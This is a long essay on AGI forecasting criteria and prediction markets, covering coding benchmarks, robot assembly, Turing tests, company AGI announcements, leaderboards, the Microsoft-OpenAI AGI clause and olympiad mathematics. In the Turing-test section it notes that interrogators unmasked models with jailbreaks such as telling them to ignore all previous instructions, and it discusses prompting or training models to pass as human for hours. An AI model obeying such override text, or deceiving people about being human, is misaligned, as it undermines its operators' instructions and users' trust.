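Even researchers who use APPS often don't run all of it. To save money, *Self-Explained Keywords Empower Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2024) used a random sample of 180 interview-level problems. A system that got 90% on a sample that size could easily score below the threshold on the full set, because the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points.

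APPS also has faults in its test cases. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), from DeepMind, reports that APPS has many false positives, meaning wrong programs that pass because the tests don't cover enough cases. The AlphaCode team's own data set had the same problem, and extra tests and filtering cut its false positive rate from 62% to 4%. APPS averages about 21 test cases per problem, but these can still miss errors because several of them may check nearly the same thing.

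False positives make the criterion easier to meet, but test cases can also reject correct programs, for instance when a problem allows several valid outputs and the test accepts only one. It is unclear how many interview-level problems have this fault. If more than 300 of the 3,000 did, a perfect programmer would fail, just as a perfect virologist would have failed the older MMLU test.

### Why the robot probably sets the date

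In early 2025 it was reasonable to think that either APPS or the robot test would be the last requirement AI met. Since then AI has become much better at programming, while robots still have trouble with long assembly jobs. The Turing test could also delay the question's resolution, though more because nobody is scheduled to run it than because AI lacks the ability to pass.

The closest evidence on assembly comes from *JARVIS* (October 2026), a benchmark in which robots build LEGO structures using only picture manuals. *JARVIS* tested nine AI models. Giving them ready-made robot actions to combine into programs raised their average score, but they still did much worse on longer assemblies and had difficulty correcting their mistakes.

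*Manual2Skill++* (2025) describes a way to make assembly easier by splitting it into stages. An AI model identifies from the manual which parts connect and how. A separate calculation then finds the exact position for each part, and the robot plans the movements to put it there. The paper uses separate stages because models that turn images directly into robot movements often struggle with long, precise work.

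Assembling a detailed model car takes many precise steps. Suppose it takes 500, and a robot gets each one right 99.1% of the time. If the robot can't fix its mistakes, it will finish the car about 1% of the time, since 0.991^500 ≈ 0.011. It would need to get about 99.86% of steps right for an even chance. A robot that notices a badly seated part and reseats it could have an even chance with much lower accuracy per step, so the difficulty JARVIS found with correcting mistakes matters a lot for this task.

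The question requires only one successful assembly and doesn't limit the number of attempts. A company whose robot had a 1.1% chance of finishing could try 100 times and have about a two in three chance of filming at least one completed Ferrari model. The robot test is therefore easier than it looks for anyone willing to keep trying.

There are also signs of fast progress. In the July 2026 newsletter *Import AI 466*, Jack Clark describes an experiment at Anthropic, the AI company he co-founded. In August 2025, its model Claude Opus 4.1 was completely unable to operate a four-legged robot through a set of tasks. In May 2026, Opus 4.7 completed all but one of them by itself in under ten minutes, although Anthropic hadn't made a concerted effort to improve its models' robotics skills. Clark also reports that robots from the startup Sunday folded clothes with a 99.1% success rate, over 778 successful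 folds. Folding clothes takes less precision than assembling small plastic parts, so this is weaker evidence about the Ferrari than JARVIS is, but a few years ago it was a standard example of what robots couldn't do.

The Anthropic result also suggests how a single system might pass all four tests. A general model that already answers exam questions and writes programs could control the robot too and report on its progress in words, which is one requirement of the "unified" clause.

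Forecasters seem to have been too optimistic about this kind of task before. In late 2024, the median forecast for Metaculus's *When will there be machine-kindergartner parity in LEGO construction?* was September 2026. JARVIS came out a month after that date and doesn't suggest that machines have mastered LEGO, although the question requires only parity with kindergartners, who haven't mastered it either.

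### Should the question include a robot?

The argument for the robot test is that people can do things with their hands, and a machine that can't is less general than a person. Much paid work is physical, so a question that a chatbot could resolve would mislead someone who wants to know when machines could take over most jobs. The test is also harder to pass by memorizing, because a robot that has memorized the instructions still has to handle the parts.

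The argument against the robotic assembly requirement is that AI could change the world without meeting it. A system that could do any job done at a computer, including scientific research, would be one of the most important inventions in history even if it couldn't do physical work. Many people would call it AGI, but the question would stay open until a system could also do the assembly.

Both sides have a point, because they want the question to track different outcomes. If the outcome is a machine that can do all human work, the robot test helps by making the question less likely to resolve yes when no such machine exists. If it is a machine that can do all intellectual work, the test mainly makes the question less likely to resolve yes when such a machine does exist, and the forecast will tend to be too late.

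Assembling a model Ferrari is a poor test even for people who care about physical skill, because a robot could succeed once after a hundred failures and still be useless in a kitchen or on a building site. A separate question about robots should cover a wider range of tasks, so that readers could see which part of the forecast comes from the software and which from the hardware.

### The tournament version

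A version without the robot already exists. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people spent four months forecasting threats to humanity and trying to persuade each other. Of these, 80 were superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments, and 89 were experts. One question asked when a unified system would pass almost the same four tests, but with Montezuma's Revenge, the Atari game from the weakly general question, in place of the Ferrari. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the results with the institute, reports these medians:

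| Group | Number of forecasters | Median date | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 32–34 | 2060 | 2035–2120 |
| All experts | 23–24 | 2046 | 2029–2097 |
| Experts on AI | 9 | 2046 | 2029–2100 |

Participants stopped updating these forecasts on October 31, 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and 2060 now looks far too late for a set of tests that no longer includes a robot.

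The institute later sent participants a survey asking for the probability of AGI by 2070, defined as cheap AI systems that can fully substitute for human labor, or an equally profound transformation. The median superforecaster gave this 13%, and the median expert 25%. Earlier, the superforecasters had put even odds on a system passing the four tests by 2060, and the experts by 2046. The numbers aren't perfectly comparable, because the survey offered no reward for accuracy and had more respondents (78 superforecasters, up from about 33). Still, the gap is so large that many participants must have expected a machine to pass the tests decades before AI could replace human workers.

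## Markets on a Turing test that nobody is scheduled to run

Some questions ask only about a long Turing test, without the robot and exams that Metaculus's general AI question also requires. Someone still has to organize the test, now that the Loebner Prize has ended.

### Two versions of a hard test

Matthew Barnett's Metaculus question *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) defines all three conditions. "Long" means the AI communicates with the judges for at least two consecutive hours. "Informed" means the judges and the human participants all have an expert understanding of current AI and the ways it fails. "Adversarial" means the judges do their best to unmask the AI, while the human participants do their best to show that they are human.

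The pass mark is lenient. The AI passes if at least half of the judges rate it as more human than at least 20% of the human participants. With five human participants, this means at least half of the judges must name a person, not the AI, as the likeliest impostor. Judges guessing at random would name the AI one time in six, so it can pass even if they name it half the time, which is three times as often as chance. The question resolves to the date when somebody publishes a credible report of a pass.

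The other version comes from a 2002 bet between the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Kapor predicted that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and Kurzweil took the other side. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), $20,000 is at stake. The Long Now Foundation, a nonprofit that encourages long-term thinking, administers the bet, and the money goes to a charity the winner chooses.

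Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, sets out the rules. Three judges each interview one computer and three people by text, for two hours per candidate, which adds up to 24 hours of interviews. The computer has to do two things:

- convince at least two of the three judges that it is human
- get a median rank for humanness at least as high as that of two of the three people

Even a computer that imitates people perfectly could fail this test. If the judges can only rank the four candidates at random, and each judge calls the lowest-ranked one the machine, the computer would pass with a probability of 9/16, or about 56%. A session consists of at least three such trials, and no rule sets how many of them the computer has to pass. Over three trials, a perfect imitator would have a 92% chance if one pass were enough and an 18% chance if it needed all three. A committee that includes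 both men or their representatives will have to decide how many passes are required.

The wager's rules set a final session in 2029, and Kurzweil or a committee member can call for an earlier one if they find the money. Having a date may partly explain why forecasters were more confident about the wager than about the long, informed test. In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave an 85% chance of yes on *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020), which asks about the wager. Their median date for the long, informed test was then May 2029, which implies only a little over 50% by the end of that year. The difference could also come from the judges, since the wager doesn't require them to be experts on AI. Traders were less sure that Kurzweil would win. Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, which resolves yes only if the foundation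 announces that he has won, stood at 60% in July 2025.

### What shorter tests have found

Kurzweil expected a long period of dubious claims that computers had passed the Turing test. One came in 2014 with a chatbot called Eugene Goostman, which he didn't accept as winning the bet. The evidence is much better now. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran randomized experiments in which an interrogator chatted by text with a person and an AI system side by side for up to five minutes, then decided which was the person.

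The participants were 126 undergraduates and 158 paid online volunteers. Some of the AI systems got only a minimal instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others also got a persona, that of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The published version, Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, added a 15-minute experiment with 205 more online participants. The figures show how often interrogators picked the machine as the human:

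| System | Five minutes | 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 56% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, minimal instruction | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5, minimal instruction | 36% | – |
| ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, minimal instruction | 21% | – |

Rao (2026) reported this for the magazine The Week in *AI has passed the Turing test*. The headline is fair if it refers to Turing's own version, because he suggested five minutes of questioning and didn't ask for expert judges. It would be wrong about either of the long tests.

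The obvious difference is time, but it's hard to say how much it matters. The drop from 73% to 59% is weak evidence of its effect, because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then and the researchers had to use another model. The comparison is cleaner for Llama, which online participants picked as the human 65% of the time after five minutes and 56% after 15, though that drop could be chance. Neither figure is much evidence of how a model would do over two hours.

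The judges probably matter more. In the five-minute games, interrogators made small talk 61% of the time and tested knowledge or reasoning only 12% of the time. They did best when they typed something bizarre or tried a "jailbreak", such as telling the other party to ignore all previous instructions. Few did this, but an expert would have two hours to try it. One Manifold trader, who had tried the online version, pointed out that interrogators should never pick the machine as the human more than half the time, because they could do better by tossing a coin. The interrogators got no feedback between rounds, so they couldn't learn that they were wrong about how people write.

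There is some evidence the other way, because how much interrogators said they knew about language models didn't consistently predict how well they did. But people who say they know about language models aren't necessarily experts on their failures. In May 2026 Jones and Bergen still listed tests of an hour or more, and tests with expert judges, as future work.

### The market behind the AGI clock

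Manifold's market *AGI When? [High Quality Turing Test]* resolves to the year in which an AI system exists that could pass such a test. It refers traders to Barnett's criteria and the Kurzweil-Kapor rules. About 1,100 people have traded in it with mana, the site's play money. Manifold used the market's expected year for the large AGI countdown clock on its AI page.

Saved copies of the market show different expected years. Total trading can only rise, so it is a better guide to their order than the dates when archives stored them:

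| Total trading (mana) | Period, judging mostly by the comments | Expected year |
|---|---|---|
| 650,000 | autumn 2024 | 2032 |
| 970,000 | April 2025 | 2031 |
| 980,000 | May 2025 | 2034 |
| 1.1 million | probably between May 2025 and February 2026 | 2046 |
| 1.1 million | February 2026 or later | 2036 and 2038 |

The copy showing 2046 is probably older than the copies showing 2036 and 2038, although an archive stored it on May 9, 2026, which makes it look like the latest in a steady slide. It lacks several comments that appear in the other two, including one that mentions an article from February 2026. The expected year therefore seems to have moved from 2031 to around 2037, with a brief jump to 2046 in between. That is still a delay of five to seven years during a period when AI improved quickly.

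### The traders' explanation

One trader asked when the actual tests were planned, and another replied that there probably weren't any. In early 2026 a trader who had just sold some shares called the market "fundamentally flawed", because a resolution seemed to require someone to bother running the test and someone to build a leading model that would deceive people for hours. The trader thought that developers would train their models not to appear human, which would delay the answer by years, and that AGI was a completely separate question.

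The market is about when a system *capable* of passing the test will exist, so Manifold could resolve it without a formal test if the evidence were good enough. But someone would have to rule that a system could pass a two-hour test without having seen it take one, and traders can't be sure that anyone would.

Traders overstate the second obstacle. Commercial models passed the short tests when given a few lines of instructions, and Jones said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that it was "relatively easy" to prompt them to be indistinguishable from people. Llama's weights are public, so anyone with enough money and computers could train it further to imitate a person. Still, a persona is harder to keep up for two hours than for 15 minutes, and an expert could identify a model by its refusal to say anything vulgar or cruel. A delay of a year or two is plausible, but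 one trader's claim that nobody will ever train an AI to lie well enough is much harder to believe.

### How much of the delay comes from the headline figure

The expected year is a mean, which can be much later than the median, the year by which traders think the event is more likely than not to have happened. When the headline showed 2031, one Manifold user added up the market's probabilities for 2025 to 2029 and got 62%, so the median was 2029 or earlier.

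The last available year, 2049, makes this worse because traders understood it to include every later year, so it is also the natural place to bet if you think nobody will ever run the test. Suppose every trader is certain that an AI could pass by 2028 but sees a 40% chance that the market will never get a satisfactory test. If they put that 40% on 2049 and the rest on 2028, the market's headline forecast will be 0.6 × 2028 + 0.4 × 2049, or about 2036. That is roughly what the market showed in 2026, even though nobody in this example is pessimistic about AI.

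The same arithmetic can't account for an expected year of 2046. If the last bin counts as 2049, that average allows a probability of at most 15% for all the years up to 2029 combined. It's unlikely that more than a thousand people abandoned their short timelines and then returned to them within months.

Thin trading is a better explanation for the jump. An early critic in the market's comments on Manifold complained that one player could swing the expected year if nobody pushed it back, and noticed that 2043 cost three times as much as 2042 or 2044. No sensible theory of AI progress implies a gap like that between neighboring years. Trading also slowed, from about 320,000 mana between autumn 2024 and April 2025 to about 120,000 between May 2025 and at least February 2026.

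So the market is fairly weak evidence that its traders became more pessimistic about AI. Some may have, but the rise to 2036 or 2038 could also come from growing doubts about the test, and the headline doesn't separate the two.

The Information's *When Will We Reach AGI* reported that Manifold traders saw even odds of AGI arriving before or after 2036. It didn't name the market or mention a Turing test, so readers couldn't tell what the forecast was based on. If the figure came from this market, the article also presented a mean as a median.

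### Is a late date a defect?

Some traders defend the test by saying that it was always meant to demand more than intelligence. The machine must also pass for a human, and they argue that this is deliberately unfair so that a pass removes all doubt. Turing accepted in 1950 that a machine might think very differently from a person and fail for that reason. This didn't trouble him, because the objection wouldn't apply to a machine that played the imitation game well.

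Kapor (2002) understood the bet in much the same way. In *Why I Think I Will Win*, he could imagine a computer with a perfect SAT score, but not one that could fool "a smart judge bent on exposing it" about bodies, feelings and other human experiences. He thought the computer would fail because of what it didn't and couldn't know. On this reading, a system that proves theorems and runs companies but can't describe a childhood convincingly has fairly failed the test.

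This is a good defense of the test, but not of a clock that counts down to AGI. In the earlier formula, P(yes | no target) is low, so a pass would be strong evidence of general ability. But P(yes | target) may be low too, so the absence of a pass is weak evidence that general ability is missing. A commenter on *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*, a forecasting team's set of predictions, says that people might still be able to tell an AI from a human long after it had transformed the economy. The commenter adds that an AI could pass and have little economic effect, for instance because regulation kept it out of most jobs.

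Others doubt that even a pass would mean much. *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (2026) cites critics going back to 1981 who argued that success reflects human culture and style more than general capability. The five-minute results support them. Interrogators mostly gave reasons based on style and the flow of the conversation, and they were often right when they picked someone as the human for not knowing something. But passing on style alone should be much less likely in a two-hour test with hostile experts.

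The long test also gets harder over time. Barnett requires judges who understand how *contemporary* AI fails, so each new model faces judges who have studied the weaknesses of the last one. A trader on Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?* argued that such judges would rely on trick questions that many people would fail too. Trick questions would matter less under Barnett's rules than under most others, because the AI only has to beat the least convincing fifth of the human participants.

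That exchange began when the creator of a series of AGI markets deleted their account and a moderator suggested settling the markets according to the Turing-test market. The moderator, who disclosed large bets against early AGI, thought everyone agreed that passing a long adversarial test was necessary for AGI, even if it wasn't sufficient. Several traders disagreed. One expected the first AGI to come from a big lab that had trained it not to deceive people, so a market that required it to pass as human would resolve a year or two late.

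## Markets settled by company announcements, leaderboards and profits

Some markets are settled by things institutions do anyway, such as making announcements, publishing rankings and earning profits, so they don't depend on anyone running a test. These markets nearly always resolve clearly and on time, but their prices depend on the institutions' motives and habits as well as on what AI can do.

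### Announcements

In early 2025, Polymarket traders gave about a 27% chance that OpenAI would announce that year that it had created AGI. On Kalshi, a US exchange for similar contracts, traders gave about 24%. On Manifold, where AGI was defined as a system that could in theory perform any intellectual task a human can, traders gave only a 14% chance that it would exist by the end of the year.

A Polymarket market resolves yes if OpenAI or one of its official representatives announces that it has created AGI, according to a copy of the rule on Struct, a site that tracks Polymarket trades. Nobody has to check whether the announcement is true. Because a company can announce AGI without having it, the announcement can be more likely than AGI itself.

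The prices give a rough idea of how likely traders thought a premature claim was. If Manifold's 14% was right and OpenAI was certain to announce AGI whenever it existed, those cases account for 14 of Polymarket's 27 percentage points. The other 13 must come from the 86% of cases without AGI, so the chance of an announcement in those cases would be 0.13 / 0.86, or about 15%. If OpenAI would announce AGI only half the time when it existed, perhaps because another company had built it, the chance of a premature claim rises to 23%.

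Manifold uses play money and has different traders, which could explain some of the gap. An announcement that failed Manifold's definition could also be sincere, because OpenAI has its own definition.

No announcement came in 2025, and the last trades Struct lists for that year's contract priced yes at a tenth of a cent. Two smaller questions about GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, resolved no. Metaculus asked whether OpenAI would claim within 30 days of the release that GPT-5 was AGI, and the question drew 121 forecasters. Manifold's *Will OpenAI say GPT-5 is AGI?* counted only statements made on release. Its criteria include a definition of AGI, but the resolution depended only on OpenAI's statement.

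OpenAI had also become less interested in the term AGI. The Decoder quotes a March 2025 blog post in which the company stopped treating AGI as a sudden turning point and presented it as one step among many toward more useful systems. In August its chief executive, Sam Altman, called AGI "not a super useful term". OpenAI could therefore build a very capable system without ever announcing AGI, so the probabilities in these markets can also be too low as estimates of whether such a system will be built.

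### "AGI has arrived"

The plainest declaration of AGI so far came from Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. On September 6, 2026, he wrote on X that "AGI has arrived", referring to OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra. He was replying to the head of Crusoe, who had called Abilene, Texas, where Crusoe built the data center campus, "the birthplace of AGI". Huang gave no definition of AGI, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI that February, and OpenAI had trained Astra on Nvidia's chips.

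The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of AI companies' claims, answered Huang within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* quotes him as saying that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". Roytburg's *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (2026) reports that Marcus also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive. Huang clearly had one, although this doesn't make his claim false.

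In March 2026, the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang when AI could start a technology company and grow it until it was worth $1 billion. Huang said he thought it already could, and added, "You said a billion, and you didn't say forever." By Roytburg's count, this was the third time Huang had declared AGI. Fortune (2026) notes that few AI researchers accept this definition of AGI. A company can reach that value for a week because investors are excited about it, so the test depends heavily on investor enthusiasm.

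Forrester, a research firm, dismissed Huang's post as closer to marketing than measurement, but then itself declared that AGI had arrived, using criteria it had published in August 2025. This is a better procedure because Forrester set its criteria before Astra existed, but the criteria are easy to meet. The first of its four stages requires a system to act effectively in a specific domain under close supervision, and many people wouldn't call that general. Marcus's own standard may be too hard. His ten-point list, written with the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage, includes writing an Oscar-caliber screenplay, which very few educated adults could do.

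None of this could settle the Polymarket contract, because Huang, Marcus and Forrester don't represent OpenAI. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, does, and when Astra came out on September 3, he told reporters he thought the company had reached AGI, but left readers to decide for themselves. OpenAI's official account didn't use the term.

Polymarket's contract for 2026 has the same wording as the one for 2025. A trader holding yes tokens could make a decent case that the hedged remark by Brockman, OpenAI's president, counts as an official representative announcing AGI. It probably doesn't, because saying "I think we're there" and inviting others to judge falls short of an announcement. Either way, the dispute would be about Brockman's phrasing, which has no effect on Astra's capabilities.

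### Leaderboards

Polymarket also runs a recurring market on which company has the best AI model. "Best" has meant the highest score on Arena, a public leaderboard formerly known as Chatbot Arena. Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of October?* reproduces the rule for October 2025. The market went to the company whose model had the highest text score at noon Eastern time on October 31, with a setting called style control turned off. A tie would go to the company whose name came first alphabetically, so Anthropic would beat Google or OpenAI.

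Arena's scores come from votes. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. Arena then finds the set of scores that best fits all the votes, using this relation:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) / 400))

A top-ranked model that leads the runner-up by 20 points should win only about 53% of their contests. Scores also carry sampling error, with a standard error of about 11 points after 1,000 votes against evenly matched opponents and about 3.5 points after 10,000. When two companies' scores are that close, the market's outcome depends partly on this error.

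Votes are a reasonable measure of which answers people like, but a poor one of whether a long proof is correct or a program will still work next month, since few visitors check. Visitors also tend to prefer longer answers with more formatting. Style control is a statistical adjustment for this preference, and a 2025 contract in Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December?* used the leaderboard with the adjustment on. Different companies can rank first with the adjustment on and off, so which company is "best" at a given moment can depend on the setting.

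*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Arena had let some developers test several private variants of a model and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4.

Selection of this kind raises scores even if the variants are equally good. Suppose a company tests 27 identical models and each gets 1,000 votes. On average, the luckiest will score about two standard errors too high, or about 22 points. Fresh votes after the release should gradually remove this advantage, but the company will still benefit from having learned what Arena's voters like and being able to release the variant that suits them. The paper also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from Arena, while 83 models with public weights had together received less than a third. Arena's organizers disputed parts of the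 analysis and invited every developer to submit more models.

A trader who wants to make money on these markets should therefore study release schedules, how quickly Arena lists new models, how many votes the leader has and which setting the rule specifies. A much better model doesn't help the traders who bet on it if it comes out an hour after the leaderboard is checked, so inside information about a launch is very valuable. Drew reports in *When Will We Reach AGI* that companies were scrambling to stop employees from betting on confidential information, and that bets on the latest OpenAI model had reached nearly $10 million in one week.

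The favorite has changed since these markets became popular. In early January 2025, Mousterou (2025) recorded an 83% chance for Google's Gemini and 2% for Anthropic's Claude in that month's contract. By June 2026, traders gave Anthropic an 85% chance of having the best model at the end of the month and had put $1.82 million into that contract. They could also bet on which model would be best on a particular day.

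In August 2026, three weeks before OpenAI's Astra came out, Polymarket had a contract on whether the model would enter the Arena Leaderboard with at least 1490 points. Orrery's *Will OpenAI’s Astra model debut on the Arena Leaderboard at a score* showed a price of 70 cents, up 14.5 cents in an hour, with only about $1,900 traded in a day. The rise may have reflected new information, but one modest bet could have moved the price as much.

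OpenAI's launch posts for Astra highlighted results on FrontierMath, ARC-AGI 3 and Terminal-Bench, which test mathematics, unfamiliar games and command-line work. These results seem better evidence of ability than a popularity vote, but they don't count toward an Arena score.

### Profits

Microsoft and OpenAI had a practical reason to define AGI, because their partnership gave Microsoft rights that were supposed to end when OpenAI achieved it. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Willison (2026) traces the wording from 2019, when OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" and make Microsoft its preferred partner for selling them.

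OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is close to what many people want to know about, but it would be hard to apply in a contract dispute. The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* asks how anyone could measure this if the systems weren't put to work, or if legal and ethical concerns slowed their use.

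Microsoft and OpenAI's 2023 agreement defined AGI by profit, according to documents that The Information described in December 2024. OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. This threshold wasn't based on a theory of intelligence, but it makes sense as a business term, since Microsoft would keep its access to OpenAI's technology until that technology could repay the investors.

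A total of $100 billion in profits would be a bad way to detect AGI. A popular chatbot that made $10 billion a year for a decade would reach it without doing most people's jobs. A real AGI could also fall short if it were very expensive to run or if competitors had one too. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that competition between OpenAI and Anthropic could leave them like Uber and Lyft, which earn money but are much less profitable than Google or Apple. And because the wording refers to the *ability* to generate profits, OpenAI and Microsoft could still have argued about whether a system qualified before the money came in.

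In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to have an independent expert panel verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). OpenAI would continue sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified that AGI had been reached. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032 even if AGI came first, so a declaration now mattered less than before, but a lot of money still depended on it.

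A panel is a sensible defense against a premature claim, though *OpenAI has an AGI problem* raises the question of who would choose the experts. But the panel would meet only after OpenAI declared AGI, so it would never meet if OpenAI had AGI and kept quiet. The panel therefore lowered P(yes | no target) in the earlier formula without raising P(yes | target). In February 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that claiming an AGI milestone for oneself was "just nonsensical benchmark hacking". A few months later, Microsoft signed a contract in which such a claim could end its share of OpenAI's revenue.

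The arrangement lasted six months. In February 2026 the two companies said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for confirming it hadn't changed. On April 27, OpenAI (2026) announced new terms, under which its payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. The announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison concludes that the clause is no longer in force, which seems right because the payments don't depend on whether AGI arrives.

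Until April 2026, OpenAI could hope to save money by declaring AGI and convincing the panel. The change removed that incentive, so for the announcement markets, the chance of an announcement should have fallen a little, even though no model had become less capable.

### The case for these contracts

Company announcements, leaderboards and profits are all quick and inexpensive ways to settle a market. Reading a leaderboard takes a minute, while a two-hour Turing test requires finding and paying judges and human participants. The best-model markets also resolve every month, so traders quickly learn whether they are good at predicting them. They can't build a similar record on the arrival of AGI, because it will happen at most once.

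An announcement can also matter in itself. Before April 2026, Microsoft investors had good reason to care whether OpenAI would declare AGI, even if the declaration was nonsense, because it could have started a dispute over a valuable contract. It's less clear that the word "AGI" alone moves share prices. On the first trading day after Huang's post, CoreWeave, a cloud company that depends heavily on OpenAI, rose 15%, and Nvidia fell 2%. The analyst Gil Luria attributed CoreWeave's rise to Astra, which he said had made OpenAI's technology the best available for the first time in about a year. That would have been good for CoreWeave whatever people called the model.

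This defense works only if people know what they are forecasting. In April 2026, Solflare's market *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* listed a 15% chance before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030. The contract pays if OpenAI *announces* that it has attained AGI, so the title could have said "announce" instead of "achieve" without adding a word.

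## Olympiad gold medals and research mathematics

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading mathematics contest for high school students, takes place every year regardless of interest in AI. Forecasters therefore avoid the main problem with long Turing tests, because somebody else writes the problems, sets the date and decides how many points earn a medal. But most people who forecast an AI gold medal wanted to know when AI could do mathematical research, or other work that takes long and original reasoning, and had little interest in high school contests.

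Contestants get three problems on each of two days, with four and a half hours per day to solve them, according to *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?*, which the research institute Epoch AI published just before the 2025 contest. Experts grade each proof from 0 to 7, so a perfect score is 42, and a correct answer without a proof earns at most 1 point. About 8% of contestants get gold. Gold required five complete solutions in seven of the ten years up to 2024, and four in the other three.

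Every olympiad problem has a solution that the organizers know before the exam and that a very good teenager could find in an afternoon. Research mathematicians have to choose their own questions, and they often don't know whether the statement they are trying to prove is true. A research proof can run to hundreds of pages and require a new theory. Research also takes far longer. OpenAI's Alexander Wei, quoted in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, estimated that top humans need about 100 minutes for an olympiad problem. A year of full-time work on one research problem is about 2,000 hours, or 1,200 times as long.

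### Why gold seemed to mean more

In late 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI safety researchers who disagreed about how suddenly AI would advance, looked for a prediction on which they differed. They settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold in at least one year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky put the chance at 16% or more.

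Christiano also wrote down in advance how a gold medal would change his forecasts. His probability of transformative AI by 2040, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did, would rise from 25% to perhaps 40%. His probability of a "hard takeoff", a very abrupt jump in what AI can do, would rise from 30% to 50%.

These numbers show how good a proxy he thought the medal was. By Bayes' rule, he gave gold a 0.40 × 0.08 / 0.25 = 12.8% chance if transformative AI arrives by 2040, only twice the 0.60 × 0.08 / 0.75 = 6.4% chance he gave it otherwise. A failure to win gold would have lowered his 25% estimate for transformative AI by 2040 only to about 24%.

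He thought the bet mostly tested an intuition about a field he had never worked in, and didn't think it had much bearing on deep facts about intelligence. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, by contrast, says that once AI can beat humans at math, nothing else fundamental will stand in its way.

The best argument for this view is that the problems are new each year, so a system can't just repeat solutions it has seen. The strongest objection is that problems that are hard for teenagers can be easy for machines. A former olympiad silver medalist made this point in the comments on Christiano's post, using the 2015 contest as an example. Five of its six problems were of types that suit a specialized program, so such a program might have scored 35 points while being far from able to solve the sixth.

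### What forecasters expected

In the same 2022 tournament, the superforecasters who expected a system to pass four AGI tests around 2060 also forecast whether an AI would reach gold level at the olympiad by 2025. They put the chance at 2.3% and the experts put it at 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

Manifold's market on the Christiano-Yudkowsky bet, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, would resolve yes if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded.

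| Forecaster | When | Chance of gold by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2022 | 2.3% |
| Christiano | February 2022 | 8% |
| Experts in the tournament | 2022 | 8.6% |
| Yudkowsky | February 2022 | at least 16% |
| Manifold | soon after the market opened | 40–58% |

Manifold's early traders look very good in hindsight, but the market price was weak evidence at the time. One trader alone pushed it from 58% to 40%, then complained that the bet would tie up the money for years. The price later rose to 85%. In a comment on the market, Christiano clarified that he wouldn't count partial credit, so an AI would have to solve enough problems completely to reach gold.

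The superforecasters did badly on AI in general. On the olympiad and three AI benchmarks, they had assigned an average probability of 9.7% to the actual outcomes, compared with 24.6% for the experts. Across the tournament's 38 resolved questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. The experts were further off on clean energy, for example, where both groups expected too much progress. Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat an algorithm that continued the current trend.

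The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on short-run questions and their views on existential risk. It had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run forecasts to trust. A forecaster who was right about the Olympiad gold medal may be no better than anyone else on the questions the medal was supposed to inform.

Metaculus's *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) covered a narrower event because the winning system has to be open source. The IMO Grand Challenge, a contest for AI builders, had a similar condition, which Yudkowsky called a "foolish little real-world obstacle" that could delay a yes after the ability existed. The open-source condition had this effect on Metaculus. In early July 2025, the median forecast was June 21, 2026. By August, two companies had reached gold level with closed models, but the median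 had moved later, to August 15, 2026. Anyone reading that forecast as a measure of mathematical ability would have thought that AI had fallen slightly behind schedule.

### Silver in 2024 and gold in 2025

In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six Olympiad problems, and a companion system for geometry solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 points, enough for a silver medal. AlphaProof can do nothing except write proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, and it took days to solve problems that students have to finish in hours.

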